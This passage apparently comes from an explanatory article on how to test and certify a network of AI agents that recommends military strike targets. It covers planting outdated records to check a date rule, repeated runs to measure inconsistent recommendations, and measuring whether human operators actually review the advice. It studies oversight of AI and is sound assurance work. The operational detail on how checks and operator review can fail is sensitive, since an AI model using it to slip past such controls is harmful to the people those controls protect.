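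The department could enforce the rule in software by blocking any target without a recent dated check. Testers could then plant outdated records in the databases and count how many get through. If none of about 3,000 records got through, that would suggest a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but only if the records were independent. Records that all used the same date format in the same database would amount to little more than one test repeated 3,000 times. Testers would need to spread the planted records across every source the agents can reach, including the summaries that agents write for one another, which can easily omit dates.

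Testers would also have to give the network the same situation many times. If it recommended striking a bridge in 60 runs out of 100 and a depot in the other 40, one successful exercise would be little help in predicting what it will recommend to a commander in an operation.

The operators need testing too. An approval rate of 99% could mean that the advice is excellent or that operators approve it without reading it. Richard and colleagues recommend recording when operators reject a recommendation, and why. Testers could also run a trial at the pace of a real campaign, include some plausible but wrong targets, and count how many the operators catch.

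Somebody would then have to write the argument, explaining why an exercise resembles a war in which the network may handle a thousand targets a day and listing the changes that would cancel the approval, such as a new database or a new kind of agent. Even a sound argument would support only the claim about dates, so a school that an analyst looked at last week and recorded as a barracks would still pass as a target.
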